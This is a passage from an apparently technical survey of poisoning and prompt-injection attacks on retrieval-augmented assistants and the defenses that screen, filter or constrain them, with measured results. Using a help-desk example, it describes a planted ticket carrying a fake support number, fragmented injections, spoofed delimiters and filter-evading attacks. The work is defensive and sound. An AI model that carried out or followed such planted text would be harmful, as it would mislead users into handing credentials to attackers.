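The researchers tried to write passages that would fail alone, but most of the successful ones also worked on their own. At best, the attack met the strict criterion on 7 of 311 questions, or about 2%. Retrieval was part of the difficulty, because Contriever returned both passages for only 149 questions, but even among those the rate was about 5%.

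Nobody optimized these passages against the target system, so a determined attacker might do better. Counting all 27 successes would have made the attack the researchers were trying to measure look nearly four times as common as it was.

### What the attack success rate hides

The same study shows that the attack success rate can also mislead when researchers evaluate defenses. A defense can stop some false answers and cause others. If $P$ is the share of questions on which it removes the attacker's answer and $J$ the share on which it introduces that answer, the net reduction is

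$$N=P-J$$

On HotpotQA with one planted passage, an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters passages and then resolves conflicts among them, removed the false answer from 20 responses but introduced it in 20 others, so the number of responses with the false answer stayed at 60 out of 100. Counting only the removals would make it look as if the defense had stopped a third of the successful attacks.

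Those counts came from searching each response for the attacker's answer, which can't distinguish a response that endorses a claim from one that rejects it. When Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed responses, they confirmed 16 of the 20 removals but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In most of the others, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning it. A language-model judge that looked for endorsement found 35 cases without TrustRAG and 11 with it. By this measure, TrustRAG was the best of the three defenses they compared, although the text search had shown no net benefit on the same responses.

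The judge also gave no clear verdict on 9 of the undefended responses and 10 of the defended ones. On 200 HotpotQA questions without an attack, it gave no clear verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct. The defense may therefore have avoided false answers partly by giving vague ones.

In the split-knowledge test, TrustRAG suppressed 6 of the 7 cases that needed both passages. But the total number of responses containing the false answer rose from 27 to 37. Dahal and Xiong counted these by text matching, so some of the added responses may mention the false answer but reject it.

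### Composition or repetition

Of the attacks that researchers describe as distributed, only a few cases in the 311-question test have passed a removal test.

| Attack | What the passages contribute | Best classification |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG with five passages | The same false claim, five times | Repetition, confirmed by removal |
| Micro-Collaborative Poisoning | Varied support for one false claim | Repetition, not tested by removal |
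| InceptionRAG | Two different false premises | Compositional by design, with help from suffixes and search |
| TopoGuard's 50 cases | Separate facts and a topical link | Compositional by design, not tested by removal |
| The 311-question test | One planted premise and one legitimate one | Compositional in 7 of 27 successes at best |

Blocking one passage stops an attack that needs every piece, but it may barely weaken one that repeats the same claim across several passages. Limiting how many passages can come from one author or source would help against repetition. It would do little against the power notice, because the attacker plants only one passage and the company wrote the other. The assistant is missing a fact about the backup site, so retrieving a fuller page on the VPN would protect the employee better than removing either true passage.

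## Defenses that screen documents and retrieved chunks

An operator can screen for planted text at several points before the model reads it, from when someone submits a document to when the retriever returns its chunks. Each kind of screening assumes something about the attack, and some attacks violate that assumption.

| Screening point | Premise | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who may write | Attackers can't get text into an approved source | Tickets, emails and web pages, or an insider's edits |
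| Removal of hidden text | The attacker hides the instruction from human readers | A plain injection in visible text |
| Signed provenance | Everyone with a signing key is honest and careful | An insider, or an employee who copies planted text into a signed page |
| A detector on single chunks | One chunk contains a recognizable instruction | A fragmented injection or a false claim |
| A detector on the retrieved set | The chunks look suspicious when read together | Fragments that still read as ordinary text |
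| Removal of outliers | A few planted passages influence the answer far more than the rest | Many planted passages, or evenly spread influence |

### Who may write and what they may hide

The simplest measure is to keep untrusted sources out of the store. If the help desk stopped importing closed tickets, the outsider's ticket would never reach the assistant, but the assistant would also lose the fixes that technicians recorded in other tickets. The company could instead import only the technicians' notes and leave out the customers' words. This would fail if a technician pasted a customer's message into the notes, and it wouldn't stop an attack by an employee who can edit the wiki.

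Cleaning removes text that human readers can't see. In Guo and Wei's tests, it cut the success of instructions in hidden page elements by almost two-thirds, but it's unclear what share of real injections it would cover. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses in which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. Roughly 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. In Unit 42's data, however, visible text was the most common method.

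### Signed documents and RAGShield

Software companies sign their programs so that users can check who built them and whether anyone has changed them since. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies the same idea to the documents in a government RAG system. Each document needs an attestation, a digitally signed record of its source, the time, the signer's key and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does). RAGShield rejects new documents whose signature is missing or invalid.

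RAGShield also strips hidden text before it computes the hash. It flags a document if this removes more than 5% of the text and blocks it above 20%. A 160-character hidden sentence in an 8,000-character page is only 2% of the text, so neither threshold would catch it. RAGShield protects against such sentences by indexing the cleaned text.

The next layer changes the ranking. Each source has a trust value $\tau$, from 1.0 for laws and regulations through 0.8 for agency publications and 0.3 for public comments to 0.1 for unsigned older material. The retriever multiplies similarity by trust:

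$$\text{score}'(q,d)=\text{sim}(E(q),E(d))\cdot\tau(d)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$, official pages weighted at 0.8 and tickets at 0.3, the help desk's guide to the VPN phone app would score 0.66 × 0.8 = 0.53. No ticket could score above 0.30, however well the outsider tuned it. But the legitimate closed ticket about an expired password would also fall from 0.71 to 0.21 and drop out of the top five.

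Neither layer stops an insider with a valid key, so RAGShield also compares each new document with the existing ones. It flags a document if it is similar but not nearly identical to an authoritative one, has too few similar documents to support it, or lies far from the average for its topic. The remaining two layers show the model where each chunk came from and keep an audit trail that can help trace an insider.

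Patil tested this on 500 passages from Natural Questions with 200 queries and 63 attack documents. In a sixth test, an insider changed one number in each of 20 existing documents, which are not counted among the 63. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attacker | No defense | Signatures only | Content checks only | RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
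| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider who adds signed documents | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden text in a signed file | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider who adapts to RAGShield | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider who edits existing documents | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 17.5 |

The abstract's claim of 0% "across all tiers" leaves out the last row. The content checks run only on new documents, so they skipped the edited ones. Patil recommends storing a hash of every approved document, so that any change requires a new signature. This would expose a silent edit, but an insider with a key could sign the altered version.

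The zeros in the other rows are weak evidence. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded on only 16 to 26 of the 200 queries (8% to 13%), whereas Zou and colleagues reached 97% in a store of 2.7 million passages. A defense that stops these attacks might not stop stronger ones. Patil's simulated version of RobustRAG, an earlier defense that answers from each passage separately and combines the results, also let through at most 0.5% of attacks. Patil simulated the signatures too, and did not run a deployed language model end to end.

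The results also don't show that provenance lowered the attack success rate. The content checks brought it to 0% without signatures, and the full system stayed at 0% when Patil turned trust weighting off by setting $\alpha$ to zero. But those checks look too crude for ordinary use. A routine policy update is normally similar but not identical to the old version, which is what the contradiction check flags. Patil reports no false positives, but the confidence interval matches a count over 200 queries, not over a batch of legitimate new documents. The checks also depend on a clean store. When 5% of the passages were already poisoned before RAGShield started, the attack success rate was 5.7%, and at 10% and above it was 12.9%.

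Embeddings are also poor at detecting changed numbers. The edited passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, so a vector-based check would nearly always treat the two the same way. In work on a later version of RAGShield, Patil found that altered figures got past embedding-based defenses 82% of the time on 2,742 passages from the US tax authority. This version instead extracts each figure and compares it with a registry of values from several sources. It stopped all 430 attacks in the main test, but it missed every number written out in words, and it works only if most of the sources are correct.

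Patil also offers a theorem. If a share $p$ of the documents has valid signatures and the attacker can't forge one, then

$$\text{ASR}\le(1-p)\cdot\text{ASR}_{\text{baseline}}$$

This holds when every document is signed, since the attacker can then add nothing. It doesn't follow for a partly signed store, because an attack succeeds by outranking other documents on a chosen question, which depends little on the share of the store that the attacker can write to. If 90% of the store that Zou and colleagues attacked were signed and the attacker could write to the rest, the formula would cap the success rate at 9.7%, but the same five texts per question could still take the top five places.

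### Detectors that read one chunk

A detector checks the content of a text, so it can work on documents that nobody has signed. Rai trained a detector for RAG called nokast-secureRAG. It is a language model with about half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own hardware. It reads the user's question and the retrieved text, then labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. A larger model wrote 5,233 examples, a second model labeled them again without seeing the original labels, and Rai kept the 95% for which the two labels matched.

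The table compares its scores with those of other detectors, in percent. The first two columns come from 659 test examples. The last column covers 120 pairs of texts that share a sentence, such as a deletion command that belongs in a software manual but not in a news item. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it labels both texts correctly.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Both texts in a pair correct |
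|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 68.8 | 12.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0 | 69.0 | 9.2 |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa | 88.8 | 7.0 | 54.2 |
| Same small model, untrained | 11.6 | 5.9 | 11.7 |
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4 | 2.6 | 75.0 |

Prompt-Guard catches nine in ten attacks, but it would also discard most of the help desk's manuals. The comparison is biased toward nokast-secureRAG because the same generator produced its training and test examples, and the same attack phrasings appear in both.

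Rai attributes much of the detector's advantage to reading the question along with the text, which seems right for the ambiguous pairs but not for most attacks. With the question left blank, the detector still caught 98.7% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of harmless texts. An operator could therefore run it once per chunk during indexing, which would avoid adding about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to every question but cause somewhat more false alarms.

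nokast-secureRAG flagged two of 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG. Before it was trained to detect instructions, the model had flagged 14.3% of them, so the training made it worse at detecting false claims. Rai presents this as a limit of the design and recommends a separate fact check. He did not test injections that an attacker had split across several chunks, tuned for retrieval or adapted to the detector.

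### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-positive rate of 2.6% sounds low, but almost everything a detector reads is harmless. If a share $\pi$ of the chunks contains an injection, and the detector catches a share $r$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Khodayari and colleagues' survey implies about one page with an injection per 100,000 web addresses. The table applies nokast-secureRAG's rates to a million chunks at that prevalence and at two higher, invented ones for stores that attract more attacks.

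| Chunks with an injection | Injections caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 26,000 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 994 | 25,974 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,940 | 25,740 | 28% |

At the web's injection rate, a reviewer would check about 2,600 alerts for each real injection. Catching the last 0.6% of attacks would barely change that number. At one injection per 1,000 chunks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alerts to be real. Rai's test had 342 harmless texts, too few to establish such a rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 0.9% at 95% confidence.

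How much false alarms affect users depends on what the system does with a flagged chunk. If a detector wrongly flags 2.6% of harmless chunks, checks five of them per question, and makes independent errors, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 12% of questions ($1-0.974^5$). Refusing to answer one question in eight would make the help desk hard to use. Dropping the flagged chunk and answering from the other four would often do no harm if another chunk covers the same material.

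### Reading the retrieved chunks together

A detector run on the assembled context receives both halves of an instruction split across two chunks. In the test with split product reviews, the detector that Jia and colleagues retrained missed far fewer pieces when it processed them in groups.

The gap arises because they built their detector on DataSentinel, which prompts a language model to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows. If the reply lacks the string, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. The model often doesn't follow a partial instruction, so the detector passes it. On a more general benchmark, DataSentinel missed 81% of the segments that contained part of an injection. Retraining on partial instructions reduced this only to 63%.

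PromptLocate, the full method, compensates for this by testing longer stretches of text. It splits each sentence wherever neighboring words have dissimilar embeddings, then runs the same group search on these segments as on the reviews. Binary search finds one bad segment among 16 in about four tests.

To find the material that a command tells the model to work on, PromptLocate checks whether a suspect stretch $b$ fits its surroundings. If $t$ is the user's task, $a$ the clean text before $b$ and $c$ the text after it, the score is

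$$\log P(c\mid t,a)-\log P(c\mid t,a,b)$$

A positive score means that a small language model assigns a lower probability to the later text when $b$ is present, which suggests that $b$ doesn't belong.

In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, removing the text that PromptLocate identified as injected lowered the attack's success score from 0.92 to 0.05. PromptLocate also remained effective against eight attacks that Jia and colleagues designed to evade it, but those tests assumed that a detector had already flagged the text. PromptLocate searches only flagged text, so it can't find an injection that the detector misses.

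That assumption reflects PromptLocate's running time, which averages 11 seconds on a modest graphics processor and 5.8 on a fast one. A sample of 76 words took 10 seconds and one of 356 words took 22. Five retrieved chunks of 512 tokens would be much longer, at roughly 1,900 words. Few users would accept such a delay for every answer, although a single pass of a small detector over the same text would be much faster.

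Checking chunks together also has to happen after retrieval. An operator can check each chunk once when indexing it, but a store of 100,000 chunks has about five billion pairs, and the retriever selects which chunks appear together. Agents add to the work because they search repeatedly. If an agent runs ten searches that return five chunks each, checking each chunk once means reading 50 chunks. Rereading all the chunks retrieved so far after every search, to catch an instruction split across searches, means reading 275.

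Even this fails if the pieces look ordinary side by side. Suppose one of the outsider's tickets gives a phone number for VPN support and another says that calling support is the quickest fix for a failed login. Together they read like a normal help page that answers the employee's question. A detector looking for text that pulls the model away from the user's task finds nothing, because the task hasn't changed. Treating every such combination as an attack would block the real help pages too. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this limit for planted text that works without an added instruction. The wording doesn't show that the phone number isn't the company's, but checking it against a list of approved numbers would.

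Dahal and Xiong's TopoGuard also examines the retrieved set, looking for gaps between topics, but both tickets are about VPN logins.

### Removing the passage with too much influence

Another approach measures how much each passage affects the answer, regardless of its content. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) reason that a planted passage has to outweigh several legitimate ones to change an answer, and that this should leave a trace. They look for the trace in attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one.

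The AV Filter adds up the attention that the answer's tokens pay to each passage and converts the totals to percentages. If the variance of these percentages exceeds 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and measures again, up to a set number of removals. With ten passages, an even split gives each 10%. If the remaining passages share the rest equally, a single passage crosses the threshold at about 25%, but two equally influential passages can reach about 20% each, or 40% together, before the filter removes one.

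In the main tests, one of the ten passages was planted, so the filter could remove only one. The table shows results in percent for 100 questions about recent news, first with the filter off and then with it on.

| Model | Planted instruction succeeds | Planted false claim succeeds | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.6 → 2.4 | 23.4 → 8.6 | 72.0 → 64.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 88.2 → 5.0 | 17.2 → 6.6 | 61.0 → 56.0 |
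| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 → 2.8 | 29.4 → 6.2 | 71.0 → 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 49.6 → 10.3 | 17.0 → 8.6 | 56.0 → 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 33.4 → 7.0 | 26.6 → 9.2 | 69.8 → 63.0 |

Unlike nokast-secureRAG, the filter works on false claims as well as instructions. It also doesn't need access to the model that answers. For GPT-4o, whose attention weights are private, the filter used those of Mistral 7B.

On four of the five models, accuracy without an attack fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. Some loss is expected because the threshold is the average variance of clean sets plus one standard deviation. If those variances followed a normal distribution, about 16% of clean sets would exceed the threshold and lose a passage. Choudhary and colleagues accept this because, they argue, other passages usually contain the same information. They state that at least two legitimate passages must support the correct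 answer. If the help desk had only one page about a new VPN fault, that page might draw most of the model's attention because it was the only useful one, and the filter could delete it.

The filter also relies on planted passages being a minority. Five copies of a false claim among ten passages would divide the attention between them and keep the variance low. Zhang and colleagues' InceptionRAG, with only two planted passages among ten, succeeded most of the time with the filter on. None of the five attacks in the main tests splits an instruction, so it is unclear whether the filter would break such an attack by removing one fragment, or miss it because the fragments divide the attention and stay below the threshold.

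Choudhary and colleagues also designed attacks that lower the variance while keeping the false answer. These succeeded up to 35% of the time in tests on 20 questions per dataset. The attacker needed access to the model's internals, the exact legitimate passages and as much as 10,000 seconds of computing per question. An outsider filing a ticket has neither the internals nor the passages, so the 35% rate applies to a much stronger attacker.

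Removing a whole passage also discards the harmless text around a planted sentence. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) try to find the sentence itself after someone reports a bad answer. The system logs the exact text that went into each prompt. Their method masks suspect stretches of that text, reruns the question and checks whether the bad answer persists. An operator could then cut one line from a wiki page and keep the rest. The method should work well against a fragmented injection, since masking any necessary piece breaks it. It is less informative when several passages repeat the same claim, because the answer may stay wrong whichever one it masks.

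## Defenses that change how the model reads and acts

Some planted text will get past every screen, so the remaining defenses take effect after the retriever has returned it. They change how the prompt presents retrieved text, how developers train the model to treat it, whether the model reads the passages together, or what the system can do with the model's output.

### Marking retrieved text as data

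The easiest change is to put markers around each retrieved chunk and state in the prompt that everything between them is data. An attacker who knows a fixed marker can write the closing marker into his own ticket and make the rest of the ticket appear to come from the developer. Generating a new random marker for every question prevents this.

An application can also alter the text itself, for example by inserting an unusual character between all the words or encoding each chunk in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. An encoded command looks nothing like the developer's own instructions, so the model should be less likely to confuse the two. But a weaker model may decode the chunk incorrectly, and Base64 makes the text a third longer. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting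 to isolate untrusted input, along with hardened system prompts.

Markers and separate sections worked well on DeepSeek V4 Pro in Zhu's experiments but less well on weaker models. Numbered labels gave little protection against Wang, Jia and Gong's optimized text.

A warning can even backfire when the planted text is a false claim. Dahal and Xiong planted one PoisonedRAG passage per question and added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With the instruction, the share of answers that endorsed the false claim, as judged by a language model, rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Perhaps a model told to be cautious favors the passage that answers most directly, which is often the planted one, but the study doesn't test this. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out a more basic limit, which is that no prompt can supply the other side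 when the retrieved evidence covers only one.

### Training models to rank their sources

Markers should work better if the model has learned what they mean. The training method StruQ separates instructions from data and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data. The "instruction hierarchy" extends this to several ranks, such as system message, user message and tool output, and trains the model to follow the higher rank when two conflict.

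Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Enemy*, argue that learning these boundaries isn't enough when an injected instruction blends in with the text around it. Their method, InstruCoT, trains the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, listing every instruction in its context and deciding whether each one violates the system prompt. The training examples place injections in the user's message, in outside data, in both, or in an otherwise empty context. Some injections stay on the application's subject, which makes them harder to spot.

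Across four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the trained models resisted 92.5% of attempts to change their behavior, 98.0% of attempts to extract private information and 90.9% of attempts to elicit harmful content. The researchers found no loss of general usefulness. For the help desk, the protection would depend largely on the system prompt. Giving out a phone number is part of the assistant's job, so the outsider's instruction might not violate anything unless the developer had written that numbers may come only from an approved page.

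Most companies can't retrain the model they use, so they have to rely on its developer. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results. In the test, which comes from the security company Gray Swan, an attack succeeds if any of 15 attempts works.

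| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that Anthropic's previous Opus model scored 5.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

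Gray Swan's newer Frontier Hazard Tracker covers more developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that, across 15 attacks, the success rate was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A company that runs an open model to keep its documents in-house may therefore lose a good deal of protection.

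### Attempts, safeguards and who runs the test

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If 15 attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time ($1-0.969^{15}$), but the measured rate was 20.0%. The rate is evidently lower because almost every attempt fails in some scenarios, while others are easy to attack.

Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports on tests in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, controlled a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and a series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the success rate for 200 attempts only to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without the additional safeguards.

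Safeguards did far more for the later Opus 4.8 in a browser. According to VentureBeat, they cut the attack success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5% when the model reasoned before acting. Operators who call a model from their own pipeline should check which of these safeguards are included, because a rate measured with them may not apply.

Models can rank differently for robustness depending on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests had average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was the most robust of the three in those tests but the least robust in Gray Swan's. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time, so indirect attacks on it were roughly 75 times as likely to succeed.

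Gray Swan is a separate company, but its work isn't wholly independent of the developers it tests. The paper on its public competition, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as at British and American government institutes. In that competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing, and the paper reports that every model failed at least some of the time.

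Simon Willison (2026) accepts on his weblog that such training makes attacks much harder, but advises against relying on it where an injection could do irreversible damage. He discusses a case where 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, this puts the success rate for similar attempts below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, though that limit may not hold for more skilled attackers.

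Ranking instructions also doesn't stop false claims, because they contain no instruction for the model to reject. Xu and colleagues point out that aligning the model can reduce harmful behavior once planted text reaches it, but doesn't stop attackers from poisoning the document store.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a defense against false claims as well as instructions. The model answers the question from each passage separately and replies "I don't know" if a passage doesn't help. The system then combines the answers, limiting how much any one passage can contribute.

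The simplest version is a majority vote on a multiple-choice question. Suppose an employee asks which of three extensions reaches VPN support, the system retrieves ten passages, and an attacker has planted two of them. The planted passages push out the two lowest-ranked legitimate ones, which leaves eight. With invented votes, the count might be:

| | Extension 4400 (correct) | Extension 4300 (outdated) | Extension 4500 | "I don't know" |
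|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight legitimate passages | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Two planted passages | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The attacker does best by backing the runner-up, and still loses 5 to 3. In general, let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes for the top two answers among the legitimate passages that must remain, and let $k'$ be the number of planted passages. No planted text can change the result if

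$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

Here the margin is 4 and $k'$ is 2, so the answer is safe whatever the two passages contain. If only three legitimate passages had given the right extension, the margin would be 2 and the attacker could force a tie.

Open-ended answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each separate answer, keep those that appear often enough, and have the model write a final answer from the surviving keywords alone. If $n$ passages produced an answer, a keyword must appear in at least

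$$\mu=\min(\alpha n,\beta)$$

of those answers. In the tests with short answers, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\beta$ was 3. With ten passages, the threshold can therefore never exceed 2.

That setting is too low to stop two planted passages. Suppose both now give the outsider's own number, while the legitimate passages answer as before. Eight passages produce an answer, so the threshold is 1.6. The correct extension appears five times and the outsider's number twice, so both survive. The final prompt lists them alphabetically without their counts, so it doesn't show the model which had more support. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.4 would increase the threshold to 3 and remove the outsider's number, but it would also remove a correct answer that only two pages contain.

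A second version combines the passages while the model writes. At each step, it adds the next-token probabilities that the model computes from each passage. No probability exceeds 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

### What the certificate guarantees

For each test question, Xiang and colleagues compute every response that an attacker could force and record the worst score. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of those responses, $a$ the reference answer and $M$ the scoring function, the certified score is

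$$\tau=\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}M(r,a)$$

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the question, the documents, the model and the defense. Tests against particular attacks can't establish this. The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls at most $k'$ of the retrieved passages, and it is useful only when legitimate passages containing the answer outnumber planted ones. Computing the score requires the reference answer, so an operator can estimate how often the defense is safe but can't certify a new question as it arrives.

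In the main tests, answers were certified against one planted passage among ten. The table gives percent accuracy on RealtimeQA (questions about recent events) and a judge's score out of 100 for short biographies.

| Task and model | Ordinary RAG | Keywords, no attack | Keywords, certified | Probabilities, no attack | Probabilities, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Mistral 7B | 69 | 71 | 38 | 62 | 37 |
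| RealtimeQA, Llama 2 7B | 61 | 64 | 34 | 61 | 31 |
| Biographies, Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 64.8 | 46.6 | 71.2 | 45.6 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 7B | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 70.6 | 38.8 |

With Mistral and keywords, the system provably answers 38% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, whatever the attacker writes. The other 62% include questions it gets wrong even without an attack and questions where an attack might fail in practice but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. A response counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, even if it also mentions a false one.

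Against actual attacks, the defense did better than its guarantee. A planted instruction succeeded on 97% of RealtimeQA questions with an undefended Llama 2, 12% with keywords and 5% with combined probabilities. The success rate of planted false claims fell from 76% to 11% with keywords and 3% with combined probabilities. Certified accuracy drops as more passages are planted and reaches zero when five of the ten passages are planted.

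The defense reduced accuracy only slightly on short answers, but it lowered scores on biographies by up to 15 points with one setting. Answering each question also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long with the defense. *Factual Yet One-Sided* objects that the number of model calls grows with the number of passages, which is a burden in live systems. Xiang and colleagues reply that each call is short because it reads only one passage.

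Later tests are less favorable. Dahal and Xiong adapted the keyword version and retrieved five passages, one of them planted. On Natural Questions, the defense reduced the number of answers containing the false claim from 64 to 42 out of 100. On HotpotQA, it removed the claim from 15 answers but introduced it in 15 others. If the adaptation kept $\alpha$ at 0.2, the threshold with five passages would be at most 1, so the defense would keep every keyword.

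*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested an attack that plants a single optimized document. Against a RobustRAG-style defense, the attack still succeeded on 43% of Natural Questions items, 39% of HotpotQA items and 20% of MS MARCO items. One document can be enough if the model abstains on most of the legitimate passages because they don't contain the answer.

### Why isolation breaks both fragments and evidence

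Isolation keeps the pieces of a fragmented injection apart. When each call contains a single passage, one call might include the outsider's phone number and another the advice about failed logins, but no call includes both. This follows from the design, at least for the voting version. The keyword version combines words from different passages at the end, so an attacker who planted several copies of each piece might get the words past the threshold. Nobody appears to have tested a fragmented injection against RobustRAG.

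The same separation also keeps the model from combining legitimate facts. In the Hartley example, the model needs the pages on the data center, the power cut and the backup site together to work out that the VPN will stay up on Friday. If it sees one page at a time, it should answer "I don't know" for each, which leaves the system no votes to count. An attacker who relied on the first two pages to suggest an outage would also fail, because isolation blocks misleading and useful combinations alike.

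Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer. They suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and applying the defense to each. The assistant would first look up where the VPN runs, then whether that site has power. Errors would accumulate, though. If each of two steps had a 38% certified rate and the steps were independent, both would be certified for about 14% of questions. A wrong first answer would also misdirect the second search.

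HODOR, which also votes on separate answers, showed the same trade-off. It weakened InceptionRAG but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA. Dahal and Xiong's results for questions without an attack don't establish how large this loss is, because their judge couldn't classify 104 of 200 HotpotQA answers from the keyword defense as correct or incorrect.

Letting the model read a few passages at a time is a compromise between reading each one alone and reading them all together. With groups of three, Xiang and colleagues eliminated a 7-point loss of accuracy on RealtimeQA and kept some certified robustness. But ten passages make only four groups, and two planted passages can contaminate half of them. *PRA-RAG* (2026) instead samples subsets of three from eight retrieved texts. Any two texts appear together in 6 of the 56 possible subsets, or about 11%, so sampling separates two related facts in different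 texts as often as it separates two halves of an instruction.

### Limiting what an injection can do

Designers can also assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and limit the damage. They usually start with least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the access the current task requires. If a question concerns outside email, the assistant could leave internal files out of the search, so the prompt would contain nothing confidential to steal. The employee would lose answers that draw on both outside email and internal files.

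Operators can also close the routes by which data can leave. An interface that never loads outside images would have blocked the last step of EchoLeak. A list of approved domains is weaker, as Copilot's list showed, so an operator has to check what each approved domain can forward. Email is harder to restrict. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injection can still send sensitive data in a plausible message.

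Asking the user to confirm each sensitive action can stop an unexpected payment or email. This works best when ordinary software displays the actual recipient, amount and attachment, because a summary by the model could repeat the attacker's account of the action. People who see many requests may also approve them out of habit. Participants in Gray Swan's competition had to hide their attacks from the user, which suggests that operators shouldn't rely on users to notice an attack.

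CaMeL goes further and prevents untrusted text from determining which actions the agent takes. It writes the agent's plan as a program in restricted Python. Retrieved text can supply values to the program but can't add steps to it. Before each tool call, a policy outside the model checks where the values came from and whether the call may use them.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize this week's VPN tickets and email the summary to her manager. The plan is to search the tickets, write the summary and send it to the manager's address. The outsider's ticket can't add a second recipient, however persuasive it is. This holds even if the ticket is split into fragments that the model joins.

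The policy matters more if she asks the agent to reply to everyone who filed a ticket. The addresses then have to come from untrusted tickets, and the operator must decide what an outside address may receive. A strict rule would block legitimate replies, but loosening it could let internal information out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticizes the choice of Python, because its dynamic types, exceptions and ability to inspect and change its own code make it hard to give strong guarantees about data flow.

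*Cordon-MAS* (2026) intervenes earlier, converting retrieved text into structured claims before any agent can act on it. The format has no obvious place for an instruction to the assistant, but it can still carry a false claim, such as a wrong phone number for VPN support, because structuring a claim doesn't verify it.

All of these limits can block an action such as stealing a file or making a payment, but they don't stop the assistant from giving an employee a wrong answer, because replying to her is its job. If she then calls the outsider's number and reads out her password, she does so outside the system, where no policy on tool calls applies. Even under CaMeL, the planted ticket could distort the summary that reaches the manager. Preventing such errors requires checking the content itself, for example against an approved list of phone numbers.

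### Defenses compared by attack

In the table, "measured" means one of the studies described so far tested the combination or something close to it, and "argued" means the entry follows from how the defense works. A whole instruction can be plain, disguised or tuned for retrieval.

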